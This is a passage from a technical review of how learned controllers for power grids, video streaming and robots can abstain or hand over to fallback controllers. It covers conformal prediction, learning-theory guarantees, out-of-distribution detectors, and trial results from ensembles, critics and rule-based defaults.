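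Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a policy's probabilities into a set of plausible commands with a guaranteed error rate. The usual version has four steps:

1. The engineer sets aside *n* calibration cases that played no part in training and for which the right command is known.
2. Each case gets a score that is high if the policy did badly, such as one minus the probability it gave to the right command.
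3. The engineer picks a tolerable error rate α, sorts the scores and takes the *k*-th smallest as a cut-off, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, the set contains every command whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.70. The set then includes every command with a probability of at least 0.30. If the policy gives 0.55 to charging a battery, 0.40 to discharging it and 0.05 to leaving it alone, the set contains two commands. A controller that acts only on sets with a single command would abstain.

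The set contains the right command with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds even if the policy's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

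However, it covers all cases together, not just those where the controller acts. If 80 percent of sets contain a single command and every error falls among them, 6.25 percent of the commands sent will be wrong. With the costs above, acting on those sets would cost slightly more than the fallback.

A shift breaks exchangeability. After a storm, the right command might get a probability below 0.30, and so be left out of the set, in 30 percent of cases instead of 5 percent. If the policy also becomes more confident far from its training data, more sets will contain just one command, a wrong one, and the controller will abstain less often.

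Control loops make the exchangeability assumption doubtful even under normal conditions, because successive grid states resemble each other and the policy's own commands affect which states come next. If the calibration cases come from a period when people ran the grid, they may include few of the states that the policy creates. An operator who later learns the right commands can compare recent scores with the calibration scores. A clear difference shows that exchangeability has failed, but a close match does not guarantee that it will hold in the future.

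*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops this assumption and presents a method that learns from feedback as cases arrive. It bounds regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average extra loss per round shrinks. This is useful when mistakes are minor and frequent, but a low average over many rounds does not rule out a serious mistake in the first hour of a storm.

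### Guarantees that survive a shift

Some guarantees hold even when the new conditions are completely different from the old ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) obtains one by giving the learner unlabelled cases from the new conditions. Its algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the training data but disagrees on many of the new cases. Rejectron abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no other classifier that disagrees substantially with the first.

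For example, two rules for controlling a battery might both match every training record from a grid with all its lines in service, but in the storm data one charges the battery and the other discharges it. The training records don't show which rule is right, so the algorithm abstains regardless of the policy's stated confidence.

The guarantee depends on the number of cases *n* and the VC dimension *d*, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm makes mistakes on at most 2ε of new cases and abstains on at most ε of cases like those in training, where

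ε = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*.

With *d* = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million cases of each kind, the limits are 6.8 percent for mistakes and 3.4 percent for abstentions. With 10,000 cases, the limit on mistakes is 57 percent, too high to be useful. A controller that acts every five minutes would take nine and a half years to record a million cases. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some classes of rules, no algorithm can improve on the √(*d*/*n*) rate by more than logarithmic factors.

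The algorithm may abstain much more often in the new conditions. The limit on its abstention rate rises by the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. In a storm that produces only unfamiliar states, the algorithm could abstain every time without breaking its guarantee.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, returned to Chow's approach and put a price on abstaining. Their method considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses where to abstain so that the worst of them would do the least damage. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs α, the expected loss per case is at most

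α × (total variation distance) + 2*d* log₂(3*n*) / *n*.

Suppose a tenth of the new cases lie outside the training conditions and the rest are distributed like the training data. With *F* = 5, *W* = 100, *d* = 10 and 10,000 cases, the expected loss per decision is at most 3.5, compared with 5 for always using the fallback. With 100,000 cases it is at most 0.9. If the training and new conditions don't overlap at all, the first term of the bound alone equals the loss from always using the fallback.

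An operator could check only some of the assumptions behind these two results. Unlabelled measurements are easy to collect once conditions change, but collecting a batch takes time and the plant needs commands in the meantime. The results also assume that the right command for any set of measurements stays the same. This assumption fails if, for example, a damaged transformer changes how the grid responds without changing any reading.

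Both guarantees also require that some rule in the class be exactly right. If the best available rule errs in a share η of cases, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below a level proportional to √η. Ignoring the constant, that level is 10 percent when the best rule errs in 1 percent of cases. An operator can't verify that a perfect rule exists. A large neural network may also have a VC dimension greater than the number of cases available, and then the bounds give no guarantee.

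### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An engineer without data from the new conditions might train a detector on normal measurements alone and have the controller abstain whenever the detector raises an alarm. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that no such method works for every kind of unfamiliar input.

One obstacle to detecting damage is that a busy evening on a healthy grid and a quiet evening on a damaged one might produce the same readings. Any detector must then either raise a false alarm on the first or miss the second. The better choice depends on how common damage is, which the normal data do not show.

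Fang and colleagues proved that even without the overlap, detection can still be unlearnable if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, can flag any individual input, and includes detectors that accept infinitely many inputs. For detectors built from fully connected networks, learning is possible in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors meet that condition, but a thousand sensors with 65,536 possible readings each have so many combinations that meeting it gives an operator no practical assurance.

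These theorems rule out a universal detector but still allow useful ones. Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. An operator can test a detector against particular known hazards, such as each single-line outage in a simulator, but cannot list every hazard in advance. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, non-uniform learnability. Under this definition, several of the negative results become positive, but detection remains impossible in some cases even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap.

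Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this obstacle because their algorithm has data from the new conditions and doesn't need to decide whether an input is unfamiliar. It abstains only when unfamiliarity could change the answer.

### Learning while decisions arrive

The results so far treat each case separately, but in a control loop, today's decision also affects what the controller can learn tomorrow. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework for this situation, usually called KWIK. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it then learns the right answer.

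Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is correct, and answers only when all the remaining candidates agree. Each time it says "I don't know", it then sees the correct answer, which eliminates at least one candidate. It therefore abstains at most 999 times and never makes a mistake. This guarantee requires the correct rule to be on the list, which the operator has no way to confirm beforehand.

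This strictness makes some simple problems unlearnable. Suppose an electrical transformer is safe below an unknown temperature between 80 and 100 degrees. Each answer narrows the uncertain range but never eliminates it, so an adversary can keep asking about temperatures inside it. The learner either says "I don't know" forever or risks a mistake.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) allows the learner some mistakes. An adversary inserts corrupted cases into a stream of ordinary ones, and the paper counts wrong predictions and abstentions on ordinary cases. Over *T* rounds, its algorithms can keep both counts to about *T*^(3/4), and no algorithm can always keep both below about *T*^(1/2). For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 1,000 and 100.

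Such algorithms often assume that the learner sees the right answer even after abstaining, but an operator may never find out what the policy's command would have done, because the fallback acted instead. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) solves this problem by updating the learner only after mistakes, which are always visible. The guarantee stays the same up to constant factors, apart from a small number of extra abstentions. However, it applies to an "oblivious" adversary, which does not react to the learner. Weather is oblivious in this sense, but an operator can tell without any test that a plant whose next state depends on the last command is not.

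### Asking for help before a catastrophe

Most learning theory assumes that a learner can make up for any mistake later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell removed this assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these chances. Small risks add up quickly in such a product, so a controller with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each five-minute step has only a 75 percent chance of avoiding it for a whole day.

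The learner can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current state. It never observes the risk. Its regret is the difference between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own.

Plaut and colleagues proved that being able to ask a mentor for help is not enough. If the share of steps on which the learner asks falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches one, so in that case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, where the safe action in one gives no clue about the next. A learner that seldom asks must guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the learner makes so many that catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

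The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy is not too complicated and that "local generalisation" holds, meaning that an action the mentor recommends in one state is almost as safe in a similar state. The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and updates it with the answers to occasional random questions. At each step it picks a policy from the list and finds the nearest state in which the mentor recommended the same action. It asks for help if that state is too far away and acts otherwise.

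Over *T* steps with *n* measurements per state, the regret shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)), and the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)). The table gives these two factors for a million steps. They show only how the bounds scale, because they leave out constants and logarithms.

| Measurements per state | Regret factor | Question factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
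| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.997 |

For a grid with a thousand readings, the theorem guarantees almost nothing within a million steps. A good summary of the grid in a few numbers would help, provided that states with similar summaries require similar actions.

An operator can check whether a mentor is available, how quickly the mentor responds, and the mentor's safety record. Five minutes may be enough for a grid engineer to answer, but a falling drone would crash before then. Local generalisation is harder to check. An engineer could try the mentor's action in nearby simulated states, but protective relays can make the outcome change abruptly. Two states that differ by 1 MW may carry very different risks if only one trips a line.

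This model compares the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of states, so it omits the harm of steering the plant into states the mentor would never have reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to decisions that change the next state. The learner and the mentor start in the same state and follow their own paths, some of which may lead to states with no way back. Under similar assumptions, both the total reward lost and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. The bounds still weaken rapidly as the number of measurements grows.

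### Abstaining with nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) considered a controller without a mentor. At each step it either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns zero, while the policy can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. The policy does well on a typical input, and its reward changes gradually as inputs become less typical.

There are proofs that caution is necessary and that it has limits. If extreme inputs are common enough, a learner that always tries the policy on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is far from the familiar ones, a learner can't safely find out whether the policy works there, so it must either risk disaster or miss a possible benefit.

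The algorithm draws a boundary around the typical input and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the space into small cells and follows the policy in each until the results show that this is harmful. It therefore allows some mistakes near familiar conditions in order to learn. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per step shrinks to zero, though slowly if each input contains many measurements or extreme inputs are common.

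The theorem assumes that inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so it covers occasional strange inputs better than a lasting change in conditions. An operator can check the logs for independence, but most plants will fail the test because each state depends on the last. The algorithm also requires a figure for how quickly the reward can change between similar inputs, which an operator could estimate only for conditions already tried.

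The assumption that abstaining is always safe is false for both the overloaded line and the unstable drone described earlier. Before using the result, an engineer would need a fallback that keeps the plant safe starting from any state in which the controller might abstain.

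## Trials of fallback triggered by uncertainty

Researchers have tested automatic handover to a fallback controller on simulated power networks, video streaming and real robots. In these trials, the handover depends on a score that should rise when the policy becomes unreliable. The trials therefore record a measure of confidence at the time of the decision, which most of the grid experiments did not.

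### How the handover works

A typical system goes through these steps:

1. A program computes an uncertainty score for the current state, the proposed command, or both.
2. It compares the score with a threshold that the engineer chose beforehand from test data.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the fallback controller's command goes to the plant instead of the policy's.
4. The fallback stays in control for a minimum time, or until the score has fallen well below the threshold.
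5. The policy takes over again.

Some systems leave out the holding period, which can lead to rapid switching. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the score wavers between 9.9 and 10.1. If the policy charges a battery at 50 MW and the fallback discharges it at 10 MW, the battery's output changes by 60 MW every time the score crosses the threshold. The switching can also sustain itself, because the fallback brings the plant back to familiar conditions, the score drops, and the policy then returns the plant to the state that caused the alarm.

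*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that ignores its camera when the images become unreliable. A gate cuts off the visual information when a reliability score falls below 0.5 and restores it only when the score reaches 0.8. The gate has no halfway setting because the policy had trained only with visual information fully present or fully absent. Flipping back and forth between the two could have disturbed the robot's movements, so the gate uses hysteresis, the same arrangement by which a household thermostat turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

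Another method is to switch to the fallback only after several alarms in a row. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, required three consecutive alarms from one of their detectors before switching a video player to its default program. This filters out isolated false alarms but delays the switch. A fallback can help only while the plant is in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. In the CoinRun experiments described earlier, the agents' disagreement predicted a fall best one step before it happened, when the character had probably already left that set.

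### Where the score comes from

The simplest score is state novelty, which is how far the current measurements are from the training data. It does not depend on the policy, so it will raise an alarm in an unfamiliar state even if the policy would handle that state well.

Other scores measure disagreement among an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks learn to give similar answers where there are data, but elsewhere their answers depend partly on their starting weights. For example, five networks might estimate the future reward in a familiar state as 89, 90, 90, 90 and 91, and in an unfamiliar one as 20, 45, 60, 95 and 130. The standard deviation rises from 0.6 to 39. The networks can be complete policies, with the score comparing the commands they would send, or they can estimate the value of a single policy's decisions.

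Dropout produces several answers with less computation. During training, it switches off a random selection of the network's units at each pass. If this continues after training, repeated passes on the same input give slightly different answers, and their spread serves as the uncertainty score.

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods in an early test. Agents learned to find a goal in a small grid or to land a simulated rocket. The researchers then moved the start and goal, or the landing pad, further and further from the training positions. A state counted as unfamiliar if its value uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the training average.

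Sedlmeier and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of unfamiliar states detected, and equals 1 if there are no mistakes. In the grid, ensembles scored between 0.674 for the mildest change and 0.958 for the strongest tested. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738, with no clear relation to how much the task had changed. At one point the dropout network's uncertainty fell sharply as conditions became less familiar, while the agent's reward was also falling. A fallback triggered by that uncertainty would have become less likely to take over as the policy got worse. They suggest that dropout's outputs are not diverse enough, as other researchers had proposed for a similar result with images.

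### Three signals on video streaming

Rotman and colleagues compared novelty, policy disagreement and value disagreement on the same task. A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of about four seconds, and the player chooses a picture quality for each one. If the quality is too high for the connection, the video freezes. The learned policy was Pensieve, a published reinforcement learning system, and the fallback was a simple rule based on how much video the player has already stored.

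The researchers used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four synthetic. Pensieve beat the simple rule in all six cases where training and test conditions matched. In the 30 mismatched combinations, it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes much worse than choosing the quality at random. Doing worse than random is good evidence of harm, because random choices ignore the state of the connection.

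To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three systems performed equally well under familiar conditions. There, the systems did worse than Pensieve alone but better than the simple rule. Under unfamiliar conditions, all three improved on plain Pensieve in their worst, average and median results. The novelty signal gave the best worst-case and average results. Value disagreement gave the best single result, probably because it sometimes left Pensieve in control in unfamiliar conditions that Pensieve could handle.

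Policy disagreement did much worse, with an average below that of random choice and a worst case far below those of the other two. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five policies had learned different but equally good ways to stream video, so they often disagreed even in familiar conditions. The threshold had to be high to avoid constant handovers in those conditions, so many real problems did not trigger the fallback. The value networks avoided this difficulty because they all estimated the results of one policy. Policy disagreement is likely to have the same difficulty on power grids, where several switching actions can relieve the same overload.

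Novelty detection was also much faster to train, taking less than eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight hours for each policy. All three scores took at most 4 milliseconds to compute, which is negligible for a player that decides every few seconds.

### Critic disagreement on a distribution network

The most detailed trial on power networks is in Zhang (2026), *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*. Each of its critics, the neural networks that estimate future reward, predicts a distribution of possible rewards instead of an average. The spread within each distribution then measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between critics measures epistemic uncertainty.

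Only disagreement between the critics triggers the fallback. Suppose three critics are each certain of the total reward but predict −10, −20 and −30. Their disagreement, which Zhang measures as the average squared distance from their combined prediction, is 66.7, and the average variance within their predictions is zero. Now suppose all three predict an equal chance of −10 and −30. Their disagreement is zero and the average variance is 100. The reward is uncertain in this case, but the critics agree on the odds, so there is no reason to think the state is unfamiliar.

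The system combines an ensemble of critics with dropout, so each critic contributes several predictions. Training also includes a term that rewards differences between critics, which is meant to stop them from converging on the same predictions.

The main test used a simulated low-voltage network with 907 buses, where the policy controlled generators, batteries, capacitors and a transformer over 24 hourly steps. The unfamiliar conditions were noisy and falsified measurements; sudden changes in load, solar output and price; and real records that the policy had not trained on, including London household consumption. For comparison, Zhang also tested four standard methods that measure how far the policy's internal features are from those in training.

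| Score | AUROC | False alarms when 95% of unfamiliar episodes are caught | Rank correlation with lost reward | Rank correlation with extra constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic disagreement | 0.986 | 5.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

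AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Critic disagreement had only a slightly higher AUROC than the alternatives, and it required 11 critics to achieve this. With seven critics, its AUROC was 0.971, below three of the four standard methods.

The correlations with harm differ much more. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the episodes in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Critic disagreement predicted fairly well how much reward the policy would lose. The standard scores had slightly negative correlations with lost reward, but these were small enough compared with their variation between models to be consistent with no relation.

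A detector can therefore be excellent at finding novel situations and useless for ranking situations by harm. On a public holiday in mild weather, demand might be unlike anything in the training data while the network has plenty of spare capacity. On a hot evening, demand might look only slightly unusual but push several lines past their limits. A novelty detector would score the holiday higher, but an operator limited to a few handovers would want to use them on the hot evening.

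This trial is also evidence against the strongest form of the claim that confidence stays high during failure, because the critics' disagreement tended to rise with the damage. However, the policy itself sends a single command without any measure of confidence. The warning came from additional networks, which most controllers do not have.

### What the handover achieved

Zhang's fallback is an optimisation program that calculates the cheapest set of commands that would keep voltages and line loads within limits. It uses a simplified model of the network's physics and plans only one step ahead.

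To set the threshold, Zhang collected states in which the policy did much worse than a reference policy and computed each one's score. The operator chooses what share of these critical states the system may miss. If the share is 10 percent, the threshold is the score that 10 percent of them fall below. The threshold resembles a conformal cut-off, but it is calculated from cases of bad performance instead of ordinary cases.

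| Permitted share of missed critical states | Held-out episodes with fallback | Critical constraint-cost gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The constraint-cost gap is the extra cost from overloads and voltage violations compared with the reference policy. At the stricter setting, the fallback also removed 90.7 percent of the gap in reward. Handing over 75.8 percent of episodes at random would remove about 75.8 percent of the constraint-cost gap on average, even with a perfect fallback. Choosing episodes by the score therefore removed roughly 18 percentage points more of that gap than random choice would at the stricter setting, and 26 more at the looser one. Moving to the looser setting cut handovers by about a fifth but doubled the share of the constraint-cost gap that remained, from 6 to 12 percent.

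These high rates of fallback may be acceptable in unfamiliar conditions, but Zhang does not report how often the fallback would take over on ordinary days. If it often did, the operator would have to ask why the network needed a learned policy. A predictive controller that Zhang ran offline for comparison kept the network within every limit. The learned policy's main advantage is that it produces commands quickly.

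The results come from a single-author preprint, and the whole trial took place in simulation. The critical states used to set the threshold came from artificial changes in load, solar output and price, so the 10 percent limit on missed cases may not hold for other kinds of shift. The optimisation program used the same limits and equipment data as the simulated network. Operators of real low-voltage networks often have incomplete records of their cables, so their fallback would make mistakes that this one could not.

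The switching rule has no holding period. It compares the score with the threshold at every step and returns control to the learned controller as soon as the score is below the threshold. With hourly steps, any switching back and forth would be slow, but a battery that charges under one controller and discharges under the other would still waste energy.

### Recovery on a robot arm

Two recent studies tested fallback on real robots. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a slot without pressing too hard or touching the circuit board around it. A safety critic estimated the risk of each proposed movement. If the estimated risk or its uncertainty was too high, a recovery policy moved the arm back towards a safer position. The recovery policy had learned from 200 examples of a person steering the arm away from trouble.

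The safety critic is a single network that outputs an estimate of the risk and a measure of how much evidence supports it. Training penalizes high evidence values when the risk estimate is wrong. Each evaluation takes one pass through the network, or about 2.6 milliseconds on the robot, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble.

Each method was trained on the real arm in three separate three-hour sessions. The table gives averages across sessions, with success measured after training.

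| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery triggered by risk, standard critic | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery triggered by risk, SEVI's critic | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery triggered by risk or uncertainty, SEVI's critic | 15 | 83% |

The two versions of SEVI differ only in whether uncertainty can trigger recovery, so the drop from 32 unsafe events to 15 is good evidence that the uncertainty signal helped. The benefit was smaller in simulation, where the full system had 30 percent fewer unsafe events than the standard critic in a task with stacked blocks and 13 percent fewer in one where the arm carried a nut to a peg.

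These events happened while the policy was still learning and trying out movements, so the trial is a better guide to safe training than to what a finished policy does when conditions change. Shithil and Liu separately tested changed conditions, where engineers most need reliable detectors, by adding distracting objects and rearranging cables. They measured how well each critic predicted which runs would become unsafe. SEVI's critic and an ensemble had both caught 82 percent of the unsafe runs under familiar conditions, but under the changed conditions SEVI's critic caught 57 percent and the ensemble caught 43 percent.

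SEVI returns control as soon as the policy proposes a movement that passes both thresholds. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that this can cause repeated switching near the point of failure, especially early in training, and list better switching as future work.

### A walking robot that learns to do without its camera

In PROOF, the robot's fallback is to walk without vision. The robot uses a depth camera to see steps and gaps, but it can also walk using only measurements from its joints and body. During training, the researchers randomly hid the terrain information so that the policy practised walking without it. They then trained a gate to recognise deliberately corrupted images.

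They tested the robot in simulation with stronger corruption than in training. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot crossed the terrain.

| Version | Rough ground | Uphill | Downhill | Upstairs | Downstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice without vision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice, but no gate | 96 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 91 |
| Practice and gate | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

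Most of the improvement came from practice without vision. The gate raised the average from about 85 to 99 percent, but detecting bad images would have helped little if the robot could not walk without vision.

Wang and colleagues also found that the gate missed 3 percent of corrupted images when the corruption was of a kind used in training, and 24 percent when it was of a new kind, such as stripes or reflections. The gate's AUROC on the new kinds was still 0.995, because it almost always scored corrupted images as less reliable than clean ones. But many of the corrupted images fell on the wrong side of the fixed threshold. An engineer who looks only at AUROC can therefore badly overestimate how well a detector will work with a threshold chosen in advance.

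The researchers tested the real robot by covering its camera, shining a flashlight into it, waving a mirror in front of it, and corrupting its images in software. They ran 180 trials, five for each combination of corruption, speed and terrain. The robot failed seven times, always on stairs. Five of the failures involved motion blur, which the researchers simulated by blending each image with earlier ones. Such an image may look normal but show the next step in the wrong place, which would make it hard for the gate to reject.

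The robot could also leap gaps and climb platforms, but the researchers did not test corrupted vision during those manoeuvres, since the robot can't prepare for a gap it can't see. If the camera failed as the robot took off, walking by feel would not help. Even with clean images, the network's uncertainty about the terrain rose mid-jump, because the edge of the gap had left the camera's view. A simple threshold on uncertainty might therefore have cut off the robot's vision just before landing. The gate also used information about the robot's own movement, and it closed wrongly on only 0.4 percent of steps during jumps and climbs with clean images.

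### Counting false alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce far too many alarms when a controller makes many decisions. A grid controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of them would give the operator 14.4 false alarms a day. The L2RPN contest's attention budget allowed only 1.5 alarms a day in the long run, which would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 percent.

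The unit over which a false-alarm rate is measured also matters. Zhang's 5.8 percent is a share of 24-hour episodes, so it means one false alarm every 17 days. The threshold of Sedlmeier and colleagues, one standard deviation above the average, applies to individual states. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16 percent of ordinary states would exceed it, or 46 alarms a day at five-minute steps. PROOF's robot makes 50 decisions a second, so even a rate of 0.4 percent means 12 wrong decisions a minute, though they would probably occur in bunches.

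Because danger is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one decision in a thousand is dangerous, and a detector catches 95 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the safe ones. Only about one alarm in 54 is real. A person who has to respond to each one will soon stop taking them seriously.

If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce false handovers to about one a month, because the chance of three together would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But successive states of a grid are very similar, so whatever causes one false alarm will often cause the next. The rule also delays a justified handover by ten minutes, and in the L2RPN simulator an overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes.

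False alarms are less of a problem if the fallback takes over automatically and nobody has to respond. However, a holding period prolongs their effect. If each alarm keeps the fallback in control for an hour, and false alarms occur independently on 5 percent of decisions, the fallback will be in control 46 percent of the time under normal conditions. A long hold is therefore practical only with a very low false-alarm rate or a fallback that is nearly as good as the policy.

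### Changes that leave the score low

A score based on the current state can miss a change in how the plant responds to commands. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish such a change from entering an unfamiliar state. If a drone picks up a heavy load, its speed and position may look normal at first, but each command has a different effect. The value networks receive familiar inputs and give similar estimates.

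Their detector learns which state normally follows another under the trained policy. After each step, five networks reconstruct the new state from what they learned in training, and large errors indicate that the plant is not behaving as before. The researchers tested it in four standard simulators by changing physical properties such as gravity, mass or motor force. The table compares its AUROC with those of two detectors based on uncertainty, one using dropout and the other using DropConnect, a variant that removes random connections instead of units.

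| Simulator | Transition detector | Dropout | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing | 0.714 | 0.583 | 0.548 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.860 | 0.376 | 0.641 |
| Pendulum | 0.696 | 0.614 | 0.625 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.750 |

Prashant and colleagues say that uncertainty estimation cannot detect changed dynamics. Their cart-pole results suggest that this claim is too strong, perhaps because changed physics eventually takes the plant into unfamiliar states. They also did not include an ensemble of value networks, which Sedlmeier and colleagues had found much more reliable than dropout. Still, comparing each step's outcome with the expected one worked better than uncertainty estimation in three of the four simulators, but this method can raise an alarm only after a command has taken effect.

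The paper also offers a guarantee that the detector will catch a chosen share of unfamiliar transitions, such as 95 percent. The paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed rate brings a high rate of false alarms, which can be estimated from its published rule. For a 95 percent guarantee, the detector raises an alarm if all five reconstruction errors are above the lowest 5 percent of errors seen in normal operation. Each network's error exceeds that level in 95 percent of normal steps. If the five errors were independent, all of them would exceed it in 77 percent of normal steps, causing 223 false alarms a day for a controller that acts every five minutes. The guarantee also assumes that unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones, which nobody can check for a change that has not yet happened.

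Ensembles have a different weakness. Disagreement reveals a problem only if the networks make different mistakes. Suppose each of five networks has a 30 percent chance of making a certain mistake in a storm. If their mistakes were independent, all five would make it together only 0.2 percent of the time. But the networks train on the same data, so they all have the same gaps. In the extreme case, they always make the mistake together, and all five agree on the wrong action 30 percent of the time.

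The CoinRun agents that always ran to the right show how this could happen. Five agents trained on the same levels would probably all run past a coin placed partway along. Different starting weights would not help, because no training level had rewarded stopping partway.

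## Conservative defaults and safety filters

If every network in an ensemble makes the same mistake, a fallback triggered by disagreement between them never takes over. Some designs avoid this weakness by not using an estimate of the policy's uncertainty. An engineer can keep the policy from acting while the plant is safe, check each command against a model of the plant, or train the policy to act cautiously in unfamiliar conditions.

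### Doing nothing while the grid is safe

The simplest rule lets a grid policy act only when some line is close to its limit. Otherwise, the controller sends the do-nothing action, whatever the policy would have chosen. Van der Sar and colleagues trace this rule to one of the winners of the first L2RPN contest in 2019 and report that all later solutions used it.

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, measured the effect of such rules on a benchmark built on Grid2Op. They trained agents with three standard algorithms to keep simulated grids running for a month: PPO, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and SAC (a method that also rewards varied actions). Each algorithm ran without any rule and with each of two rules:

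- The **idle** rule does nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its capacity.
- The **recovery** rule also applies only below 95 percent. It restores the grid's original layout one substation at a time, starting with the one that differs most, and does nothing if the layout is already the original.

Under both rules, the policy takes over when a line reaches the threshold. The table gives the average share of the month that each agent survived.

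| Grid | Algorithm | No rule | Idle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | DQN | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 14 substations | PPO | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 14 substations | SAC | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 36 substations, random outages | DQN | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 36 substations, random outages | PPO | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 36 substations, random outages | SAC | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 118 substations, random outages | DQN | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
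| 118 substations, random outages | PPO | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 118 substations, random outages | SAC | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

On the smallest grid, the idle rule extended DQN's survival from about two days to 24. The rules also helped on the larger grids, but the best agent there lasted only about eight days.

The rules were active during both training and testing, so the gains may have come from blocking harmful commands or from letting the policy spend its training on overloads instead of calm periods. Van der Sar and colleagues separated these effects by training PPO agents with one threshold and testing them with another, on a grid with 14 substations and no line attacks. The table gives the percentage of the month survived.

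| Threshold in training | Tested at 80% | Tested at 90% | Tested at 95% | Tested at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45 | 75 | 79 | 76 |
| 90% | 27 | 68 | 85 | 85 |
| 95% | 19 | 67 | 87 | 96 |
| 99% | 18 | 58 | 87 | 97 |

Agents trained with a 95 percent threshold survived 87 percent of the month when tested at that threshold. Lowering it to 80 percent let them act in states that their training had excluded, and survival fell to 19 percent. The networks were identical in both tests, so the extra commands caused the loss. An agent that always did nothing survived 21 percent of the month, slightly longer than the trained agents did at 80 percent.

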